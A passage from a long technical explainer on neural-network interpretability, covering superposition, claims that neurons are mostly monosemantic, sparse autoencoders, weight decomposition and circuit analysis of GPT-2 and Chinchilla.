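The scheme fails when A and C are active together. Their arrows point in largely opposite directions and nearly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while B, which is absent and lies between them, reads 0.62. Adding the bias makes this worse, because A and C fall to zero and B, at 0.31, becomes the only feature in the output.

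The arrows for A and C add up to an arrow of length 0.62 that points exactly along B. The hidden activations are therefore identical to those that B alone would produce at a strength of 0.62, so no method of reading the hidden units could reveal which of the two happened.

Whether the scheme is worth using depends on how often such collisions occur. Five of the ten pairs are not neighbours. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, then only 2% of the inputs with at least one active feature have more than one, and only about 1% have a harmful pair. Giving two features a hidden unit each and ignoring the other three would fail on about 60% of those inputs, so overlapping is clearly better. But if each feature is active half the time, 84% of the inputs with any active feature have at least two, and errors are frequent.

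The trained toy models behaved accordingly. When features were often active, the network kept only as many as it had hidden units and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, it began to store extra ones in overlapping directions, sometimes in regular shapes such as the pentagon in this example. The hypothesis seemed plausible for language models because most of what they learn is irrelevant to most sentences; for example, Korean grammar and HTTP requests seldom come up together.

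Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to respond to more than one feature. The first hidden unit in the example has a value of 1 for A, 0.31 for B and E, and a negative value for C and D. Somebody who watched only that unit would see it respond to three unrelated features.

A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition, which is the main point of *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Suppose a network has two features and two neurons. The first feature sets both neurons to 1, and the second sets them to 1 and −1. The first neuron responds to both features, so it is polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, and half the sum and half the difference of the two activations recover both features perfectly, even when they are active together, so this isn't superposition. The toy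 model shows that superposition can happen, but not that it explains any particular neuron in a large network.

### Cammarata's case that neurons are already clean

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata withdrew his support for the original evidence, which he had helped produce. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that he and others misread the polysemantic neurons they found. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and started OpenAI's project to explain the neurons of GPT-2, and he now works at Goodfire, an American interpretability research company. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

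In his view, a neuron usually has one main meaning and several others that grew out of it, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In one of his examples, a neuron in a language model first learned to detect the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". Each step is reasonable, but the last phrase doesn't contain the letters the neuron first detected, so a person who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

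Sometimes a neuron's inputs share a meaning that the observer can't see at first. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses containing what looked like random characters. The characters were in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found that they involved "pr" as well.

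He also has a new explanation of the cat and car neuron, 4e:55. He says it detects V shapes, which appear both in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. According to the Hindustan Times, the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames and that rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

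This is better evidence than a label that only fits the old examples, because the V-shape account also covers new objects and identifies things that should not activate the neuron. But it also has to explain the whiskers, fur and shiny metal that *Zoom In* reported in 2020. The news site HeadTopics reports in *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Researchers could measure how much of the response comes from the shape by comparing the neuron's response to plain drawings of a V with its response to cat faces that have a rounded outline. If the plain V had little effect, "V shape" would describe what cats and cars have in common rather than what the neuron detects.

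Cammarata also rejects the other main piece of evidence from *Zoom In*, the car feature that seemed to spread into dog neurons. Storing a feature in a combination of neurons is useful only if a later part of the network recovers it from that combination, as Wᵀ does in the toy model. He reports that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the dog neurons. To his knowledge, nobody has published another circuit of the same kind.

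The last layer of InceptionV1 is a harder case for him because almost none of its neurons had been easy to interpret. He blames the network's design. When he retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

That seems to conflict with the 2023 experiment on human judges, in which networks with more modern architectures did no better than the original InceptionV1. The two results may measure different things. Zimmermann and his colleagues tested whether people could predict a unit's response from a few images, while Cammarata has spent years studying this network and asks whether he can find a meaning for each neuron. Running the 2023 test on his retrained version would show whether other people find it clearer too.

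### How the percentages came about

The essay became known for its numbers, and they rest on different standards.

| Network | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2023 | Neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured over half of the variation in activation | 1.7% of about 307,000 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons that Cammarata, working with AI tools, judged to have one main meaning | About 70% of a random sample of 500 |
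| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | "Neuron poles" with one main job, often with small related offshoots | Roughly 90% |

An explanation can name a neuron's main meaning correctly and still fail the 2023 standard, which also requires it to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. The 2026 standard is easier to meet because it asks only for a main meaning and allows offshoots. Thezvi likewise says that interpretability did not jump from 1.7% to 90% on a like-for-like comparison. Better AI tools probably account for some of the rise too, but these figures can't show how much.

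Sampling error is a minor issue, since with 500 neurons a result of 70% has a margin of about four percentage points either way. The judgement of what counts as one meaning matters much more. In a note on the Qwen figure, which comes from what he calls preliminary audits, Cammarata writes that the share of poles with a single job varies with how many weak activations the judge includes and with what the judge views as "one thing". About 7% of the poles had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained.

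He gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic. It activates strongly on text about the ship and weakly on subjects such as other voyages and steam engines. His tool also reported seemingly unrelated functions for this neuron, but these were cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it analyzed only the preceding text. People with the same data could disagree about whether this neuron is clean, depending on whether they count ships, voyages and steam engines as one topic.

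Results also depend on whether we count neurons or their poles, the positive and negative sides of their output. In many recent language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies it by the other. The product can be strongly positive for some inputs and strongly negative for different ones. If a neuron were strongly positive for ships and strongly negative for tax law, each pole would have one clear meaning, but a person explaining the neuron would have to give it two. If 90% of poles have one main role, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main role at each pole, and the two roles may be unrelated.

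According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thought that the work defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. He found the work interesting, but several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him, and he called it "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Part of this disagreement may be about words. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) assume that polysemantic neurons are widespread in language models, and they use several AI agents to give a neuron more than one description where it needs them. Cammarata says that a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. Both accounts could lead to the same list of meanings for the same neuron. They differ over why those meanings are together, and the percentage of clean neurons is very little help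 in answering that question.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They replace the question of whether a neuron "has one meaning" with questions they can answer by measurement. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token through only some of its neurons.

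They first set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in each run of the network. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If this holds up, a person can largely ignore the weak activations, whose meanings are the most mixed.

An average can hide large effects in rare cases, though. A rise of 2.9% might come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from predictions that are unchanged on 99 tokens out of 100 and almost four times as bad on the remaining one. The difference matters to someone looking for rare and dangerous behaviour.

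Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a given neuron and which later neurons use its output, and sorted its activity into groups they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado and has a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

In the last part of the study, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Another AI model, acting as a judge, used a neuron's description to distinguish passages that activated it from random text, with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text is mostly about something else. A judge given only the description "American states" would do well even if the neuron responded to Colorado alone.

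In the next, harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its activations with the values the judge predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are hard to dismiss as an illusion of the kind found in BERT, because a description that merely summarised the top examples from one collection would be unlikely to restore the model's behaviour or lead to a stronger example than any in the collection.

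Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model's computation as the features from sparse autoencoders. A description is sparse if few of its parts are active at a time, and sparse autoencoders are second networks trained to break activations down into simpler parts. The result was surprising because many researchers had given up on neurons and turned to sparse autoencoders instead.

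Many earlier studies examined only what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examine what a neuron adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a program that cracks passwords and for a question about the author of a Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel is attributed to John, and in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. An automated description of what activates the neuron didn't mention the name.

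Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure does not count neurons that contribute one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others, although a person explaining such a neuron would have to know about both.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) also tested whether single neurons are useful. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. So their meanings are accurate enough to be of some practical use.

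### What neurons do in combination

Nanda's second objection would apply even if every neuron had a main meaning. According to the Hindustan Times, he doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might be harmless by itself but be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

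The example is deliberately absurd, but its logic is sound, as the two inputs of the nine-parameter network showed. A list of what each neuron means doesn't describe what the network does when several neurons are active together, and a thousand active neurons form 499,500 pairs, before counting larger groups.

Describing every neuron would partly solve this problem, because a combination of neurons can affect the network's behaviour only if something later in the network responds to it. If a later neuron responds to points and socks together, a researcher who described every neuron would find it. This is why Cammarata hopes to map whole networks. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he argues that understanding all of a network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explanation limits what the neighbouring ones can be.

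The answer works only if the map is nearly complete, and a rare combination might lie in the gaps. In a model with two million poles, leaving 2 to 4% unexplained would mean 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles. Weak activations are another gap, because many small contributions can add up to a large one, which a description of each neuron's strong activations would not reveal.

Facts are an example of many neurons working together. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person can understand why each one is involved. This makes superposition less of a worry, but the full explanation still isn't short.

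The choice of text is also a problem. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies to both Goodfire publications that researchers hope to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike a model's training data. A description that works on ordinary text may not hold in those situations. If a neuron has a mode that appears only with very unusual prompts, a collection of 10 billion tokens may contain no example of it.

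### Findings that would decide between the two accounts

Superposition and recursive generalization are different explanations for why one neuron responds to several things. They make different predictions, which researchers can test without first agreeing on what counts as one meaning.

| Test | Prediction of recursive generalization | Prediction of superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller network on the same data | Each neuron covers a broader category | Neurons mix more unrelated things |
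| Follow a neuron through training | New meanings grow out of earlier ones | New meanings can appear without any link to earlier ones |
| Train again from different random weights | Similar groups form again | The groups differ from one run to the next |
| Look at the later neurons | They use the group as a whole | They combine several neurons to recover one member of the group |

Cammarata has some evidence for his view on network size. He trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range in size, and the smaller ones had coarser neurons. For example, a small network had a single neuron for many kinds of car where a larger one had a neuron for each kind. He also followed the least legible neurons he could find in the original architecture through training, and reports that they expanded to respond to neighbouring features. Both results come from image networks that he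 trained himself. A comparable study of language models by people with no stake in the answer would be stronger evidence.

Both accounts could also be right about different parts of the same network. Strong activations might follow recursive generalization while weak ones carry features in superposition. To find out, researchers could look for features that they can recover accurately from many weak activations but not from any single neuron, and remove those activations to see whether the model loses a specific ability. Tigges and colleagues measured a small average loss, which suggests that little of the model's ordinary performance depends on such features, but the model might still use them for rare knowledge.

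The most useful control would test the judges, because a person determined to find a common theme can often find one. Specialists saw no theme in 4e:55 for years before "pointed things" came to mind. Researchers could create false neurons by mixing the top examples of two real neurons chosen at random, and give them to the judges unlabeled among the real ones. If people or AI agents found one main meaning in 10% of the false neurons and 90% of the real ones, the Qwen figure would be strong evidence for Cammarata. If they found one in 70% of the false neurons, most of his result would come from the judges' ingenuity.

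## Features as the parts to be explained

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions instead of examining single neurons. The main tool for this since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work on sparse coding from the 1990s. Because an SAE is trained separately from the model, researchers also have to show that its features belong to the model and are not a product of the method.

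### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder, the first half of an SAE, takes the activations of one layer for one token and calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary. Nearly all the strengths are zero. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, which should come close to the original activations. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a large set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, write the two steps like this:

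strengths = σ(W_enc × activations + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec × strengths + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. The function σ sets a strength to zero if it is below a threshold, which training adjusts separately for each feature, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

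The number λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes the use of features. With λ at zero, the SAE could use any number of features without penalty. If the loss consisted only of the second term, the SAE would minimize it by using no features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the dictionary has three features that people have labelled "volcano", "Italy" and "Vesuvius". A sentence about Vesuvius gives the neurons activations of 1.2 and 1.8. For simplicity, the biases are zero, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and every threshold is 2.

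| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Strength | Adds to the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | (1, 0) | 1.2 | 0 | nothing |
| Italy | (0, 1) | 1.8 | 0 | nothing |
| Vesuvius | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.72 + 1.44 = 2.16 | 2.16 | (1.296, 1.728) |

The reconstruction misses the first activation by 0.096 and the second by 0.072, so the squared error is 0.0144. "Volcano" at 1.2 and "Italy" at 1.8 would have reproduced the activations exactly, but with two active features instead of one. When λ is 0.1, the total loss is 0.1144 with one feature and 0.2 with two, so training favours "Vesuvius". When λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.0244 and 0.02, so training favours "volcano" and "Italy". The activations are the same in both cases, so the researcher's choice of λ determines the explanation. The calculation does not test which of the two explanations matches what the rest of the network uses.

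The number of features an SAE keeps active also matters in experiments where the true features are known. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a test on artificial data built from 128 known features. An SAE that kept 20 features active on each input recovered 98.4% of the known features, while one that kept 50 active recovered 23.4%. Nobody knows how many features an SAE should keep active for a language model.

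### From thousands of features to millions

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) started with a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. The dictionary it studied most closely had 4,096 features, and the largest had about 131,000. In May 2024 Anthropic extracted 34 million features from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. Fewer than 300 of them were active on an average token, and about 65% were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. OpenAI followed within weeks with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

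Outside researchers mostly use public dictionaries, which are smaller but cover more layers. Google DeepMind (2025) announced Gemma Scope 2 in December and said it knew of no larger open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. The release covers the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required storing about 110 petabytes of data. In May, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) added SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone can browse the features in an older dictionary for Gemma 2 on the website Neuronpedia.

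| Model | Layers | Features in each dictionary | Active on one token, per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Layer 12 | 1,048,576 | About 107 |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | Four layers of each model | About 1 million | 10, 50 or 150, depending on the version |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | All 48 | About 131,000 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All 64 | About 82,000 | 50 or 100 |

A person who spent a minute on each feature and worked 2,000 hours a year would need almost nine years to inspect one of the million-feature dictionaries. Anthropic's 34-million-feature dictionary would take 283 years, or about a century if the person skipped the features that were never active. Each of these dictionaries covers a single location in the model.

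Inspecting only the features active on one token is far quicker. A hundred features take an hour and forty minutes. But each of the 64 layers of Qwen3.5-27B has its own hundred, so inspecting all 6,400 features for one token would take nearly three working weeks. Later tokens would go faster, because many features would come up again.

So the unreadable mass of numbers has partly just changed form, and by parameter count it has grown. Each SAE for Qwen3.5-27B needs 5,120 × 81,920 numbers for its encoder and as many again for its decoder, about 839 million in all. The 64 SAEs together have about 54 billion, twice as many as the model they describe. But they reduce a layer's state on one token from 5,120 activations to at most 100 feature strengths, each with a label. If the labels are right, this is useful because people can look up the features they need without reading the rest. It helps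 much less with a question about the whole model, such as whether it ever does some dangerous thing, because any of the features might matter.

### Families of features

Olah expected features to form families, which would make their large number easier to handle. He thought a language model would have families for emotions and for famous people, because an earlier study had found such families of neurons in a network trained on images and text. He also thought that undoing superposition would reveal these families. SAEs were built to undo superposition, so their dictionaries are a reasonable place to look for them.

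Some features do form families. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2. When it links similar features between a dictionary of 768 features and one of 1,536, they form separate clusters, which it calls latent families. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that some language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. A person who knows this needs only a description of the circle and each day's position on it, not seven unrelated features.

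The circle also shows how an SAE can obscure the fact that its features belong to one family. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. With 12 evenly spaced directions, every point is within 15 degrees of the nearest one, so the error is at most 0.26. With 24 directions, the maximum error falls to 0.13. Training can keep reducing the error by adding directions, but a person counting the features would then find 24 concepts where the network has one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) studies how dictionaries grow when features form continuous shapes such as circles.

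The general features that would serve as a family's headings can also be inactive where they apply. In the worked example, the sentence is about a volcano, but when λ is 0.1 the "volcano" feature has a strength of zero because the "Vesuvius" feature already represents that information. Researchers call this absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't mean the information is absent. A person who used the "volcano" feature to search for volcanoes would find most of them but miss Vesuvius, and couldn't tell from the label that it was missing.

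Sorting every feature into a family would still leave a long list. If families had 100 members on average, Anthropic's 34 million features would form 340,000 families, and examining each for a minute would take almost three years of work. A dictionary of a million features would take about a month, which is manageable. But nobody seems to have shown that families cover most of a large dictionary, and more than two years after Olah's essay, McDougall and colleagues still listed the search for families of features that work together as an open problem.

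### Features that change with the dictionary

A larger dictionary keeps some of a smaller one's features and adds some that the smaller one missed, but it also splits many broad features into narrower ones. For example, a feature for volcanoes might split into features for Vesuvius, Etna and volcanoes in general. If features were natural parts of the model, the larger dictionary would keep all of the smaller one's features and only add new ones. Under the four tests, an explanation should have few parts, but splitting makes the number of parts depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

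The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* show no sign of a natural size. As they double four times, from 768 features to 12,288, the squared error falls from 2.72 to 1.46, while the number of features active on a token rises only from 35 to 44. But each doubling reduces the error by a smaller percentage, from 18% for the first to 10% for the last. If every further doubling removed another 10% of the remaining error, reducing it to a tenth of its current value would take 22 doublings and about 50 billion features, for one layer of a model that has 124 million parameters.

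Dictionaries of the same size differ too. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. About 35% of the features in one SAE had no match in the other eight. More training runs would find matches for some of these, but the unmatched share fits a curve that levels off above zero.

A defender of SAEs could reply that the model has more features than any dictionary can hold, and that each run finds a different sample of real ones. If so, larger dictionaries should overlap more, because they come closer to holding every feature, but the measured overlap falls as dictionaries grow. The defence could still be right, because larger dictionaries also include more rare features, which are harder to learn from the same data. The features that activate most often tended to appear in all nine runs, and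 the rarest tended to appear in only one. Somebody looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour would therefore be relying on the least repeatable part of the dictionary.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

A list of active features explains a layer only as far as the reconstruction matches the layer's real activations. Researchers test this by running the model with the reconstruction in place of the activations and measuring how much worse its predictions get. For the largest of the GPT-2 dictionaries, the reconstruction avoids 97% of the damage that setting the activations to zero would cause. This is weak evidence that the reconstruction is nearly complete, because zeroing all of a layer's activations does so much damage that almost any reasonable approximation would score well by comparison.

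Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite a less favorable measure for OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary. When the dictionary's reconstruction replaced one layer of GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The reconstruction error could also contain what an investigator is looking for, and an explanation in terms of features would leave it out. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs introduce errors and miss some features completely, and they ask other researchers to measure how much this matters.

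The leftover error also complicates interventions. Suppose a researcher deletes the "Vesuvius" feature in the worked example and puts the edited reconstruction back into the network. The activations become 0 and 0. This removes both the feature and the error, which was −0.096 for the first activation and 0.072 for the second, so the researcher can't tell which change affected the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding the error back, which leaves activations of −0.096 and 0.072 and isolates the effect of the feature.

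An edit that changes a model's answer as intended can still mislead researchers about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, published by Makelov and others in 2024, in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating a normally dormant pathway. The edited direction combined a part that correlated with the concept but had no influence on the output and a part that could influence the output but was normally inactive. The edit worked even though the model does not normally use this direction.

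### Sensible features in networks that have learned nothing

The labels on features often look convincing. A useful check, like the earlier one for saliency maps, is whether the method also gives convincing results on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies this check to SAEs trained on transformers, the usual kind of language model, which have attention layers and layers of neurons. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the SAEs got similar average interpretability scores whether the transformer was trained or random, in several of the settings tested.

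This is possible because a random network still passes on information about its input. Each token enters the network as its own list of numbers, and random layers scramble the list without erasing it. An SAE could find a direction for the token "volcano", and every passage that activated it would contain the word. The label "volcano" would accurately describe a regularity in the text, even though the network had learned nothing about volcanoes.

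Features from trained networks may still be meaningful, but a coherent set of examples is no evidence that the network computes anything with them. Researchers need a comparison with a random network, or an intervention, before they can say that a feature's stated meaning applies to the model rather than to the text. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the same idea to the SAEs themselves by comparing trained ones with random baselines.

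### Detecting known things and finding unknown ones

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, which uses only a weighted sum of the activations, at detecting harmful intent in what users wrote to a chatbot. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of text it had not been trained on. No single SAE feature detected harmful intent well. A classifier that combined about twenty features could fit its training examples but did clearly worse on unfamiliar text. A probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did worse on unfamiliar text, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

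The team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues, including several members of the team, wrote later that year that they were "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They released Gemma Scope 2 anyway because they still saw a use for SAEs in debugging strange behaviour and tracing computations through several layers.

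Other comparisons point the same way, with some caveats. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse a test of steering a model's output into a chosen language. A direction calculated directly from the activations scored 84.5, while one calculated from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only cause of the gap. In text classification, SAEs outperformed a baseline that used only the last token's activations, but much of their advantage disappeared when the baseline could use the whole text.

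All of these tests require someone to know in advance what to look for. A linear probe needs labelled examples of harmful requests, and a method trained on those examples would be expected to beat a dictionary made for no particular purpose. SAEs need no labels, and Peng and colleagues recommend a different role for them in the title of a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Even critics, such as Lamsiyah and colleagues in their survey, accept that a dictionary can help with open-ended exploration. For example, nobody at Carnegie Mellon would have thought to train a probe to find out whether Pomerleau's driving network was relying on a triangle of grass, but a list of the features most active on the highway might have included the grass even if nobody suspected it.

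The faults described above also matter less when a dictionary is used for discovery. If a feature appears in only one of nine training runs but leads a researcher to suspect that the network steers by the grass, they can confirm this by covering the grass in the pictures and checking whether the steering changes. The dictionary has then been useful, whether or not the feature was a natural part of the network. But finding nothing suspicious in a dictionary is weak evidence of safety, because a worrying feature might have been absorbed, missed or left in the error.

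### Taking the weights apart instead

Activations are the results of a computation that the weights carry out. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore break up the weights, using a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. It splits each grid of weights into simple pieces, each of which measures how far the incoming activations point in one direction and writes that amount in another. The pieces add up almost exactly to the original weights, so unlike an SAE's features, they are parts of the model itself.

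A grid of weights can be divided in endless ways, and the method looks for a division in which each input needs as few pieces as possible. A helper network predicts which pieces are needed for a given token. Training then removes the others, wholly or partly, and penalises any change in the model's output. Removing all the unneeded pieces together is not a sufficient test, because two of them might cancel each other out, so that removing both has no effect but removing either one changes the output. The method therefore also searches for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and penalises that change too.

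Without this requirement, training could produce a separate piece for every example, and switching them on one at a time would reproduce all the outputs perfectly. This would resemble splitting but amount to a lookup table. The requirement prevents this because some of the supposedly unneeded pieces may be switched on at any moment, and pieces made for single examples would then interfere with one another. It also matters for the test of separate effects, because a person can leave out the unneeded pieces without studying their combinations.

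Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but training used only 9,972, and each token required 205 on average. The 9,972 pieces are fewer than the model's 12,288 neurons, even though they also cover the attention layers. A person could inspect them all in about a month. One piece responds to words such as "and", "or" and "but". The researchers edited another by hand, which changed the emoticons the model predicted.

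When the researchers varied the number of pieces available eightfold, the number in regular use also stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. By contrast, transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly every feature they were given. The steady count is the best evidence so far that a method can find a number of parts that doesn't depend on the researcher's choice, though the evidence comes mainly from small models.

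The pieces do less well on faithfulness. If the model keeps only those that the helper network marks as needed, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 8 to 12% of its training. That is similar to the figure for GPT-4's dictionary, though here the researchers replaced almost the whole model rather than just one layer. A deliberate search can also find removals that damage the predictions. After 20 steps, the distance between the original and altered predictions is 0.83, where 0 means no change, and after 320 steps it is 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the model to be much more resistant to such searches, but they don't think complete resistance is desirable, since tiny effects from thousands of inactive pieces can always add up in some contrived combination.

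Another drawback is the size of the helper network. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A person can read the pieces without understanding the helper, but to learn which 205 of them matter for a new sentence, they have to trust the helper's answer or remove pieces and test the effect themselves.

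*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) demonstrates a different decomposition on Qwen-3-8B, a model with over a hundred times as many parameters. It breaks up the activations and weights together and ties each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which narrows down the many possible ways of dividing the weights. The pieces therefore depend on the features, and may change if the features vary with the size of the dictionary or the starting values, as an SAE's do.

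## Circuits and how short they can be made

A complete list of correctly labelled parts doesn't explain how a network produces an answer. In the nine-parameter network, one hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on and the other responds only when both are on. Their weights to the output are 1 and −2, so the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. With weights of 1 and −1, the output would be 1 when at least one input is on. With weights of 0 and 1, it would be 1 only when both are on. The two neurons would have the same labels in all three networks, so a person who knew only the labels couldn't say what the network does.

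*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a model as a graph whose nodes are parts such as neurons and whose edges are the ways these parts affect one another. A circuit is a piece of the graph responsible for some behaviour, and it includes the connections as well as the parts. To test a proposed circuit, researchers remove everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues remove a part by fixing it at its average value instead of zero, because zero could disturb any later parts that rely on that average.

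### Twenty-six attention heads to choose a name

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small fills in the missing name at the end of a sentence. In one example, Mary and John have gone to the store, and the model has to complete "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Most of the circuit consists of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. A head calculates a query at the current token, and a key and a value at each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head copies to the current position. Researchers say the head "attends" to that token.

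The circuit's rule is to find the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that is left. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name is a repeat. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where they change the queries of a group called name mover heads so that these attend less to "John". The name movers put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

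Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the model's output. They replaced a head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change affect only one path through the model. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head mattered on that path. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes, although the rule these heads carry out can be stated in one sentence.

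Even so, the circuit leaves a lot out. Some of its heads make the right name less likely, and Wang and colleagues can only guess that this keeps the model from being too confident. The sentences they used for the averages had names in the same places, so the circuit explains which name the model picks but not why it says a name at all. They didn't analyse the layers of neurons. After the first layer, removing any one of these did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. The circuit also failed the hardest of their own tests.

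### The same tools on a model 600 times larger

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. The paper studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which requires it to know the right answer and output the letter next to it. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% when it had to give the letter, about the same as guessing, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68%.

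Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 layers of neurons, or 5,200 nodes in all. Lieberum and colleagues found that 45 of them supplied 80% of the direct positive contributions to the correct letter's score. The most interesting nodes were heads that attended to the correct letter and copied it. Their queries and keys seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item". The researchers could compress these queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting the model's performance on ordinary questions.

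Lieberum and colleagues first checked the description "nth item in a list" on items labelled A, B, C and D. The third item in that format is always C, so the test could not separate position from letter. When they replaced the labels with random letters, the description explained only part of what the heads did. A narrow set of examples had made a partial description look complete, as it had for the neurons in BERT that looked like date detectors in one collection of text.

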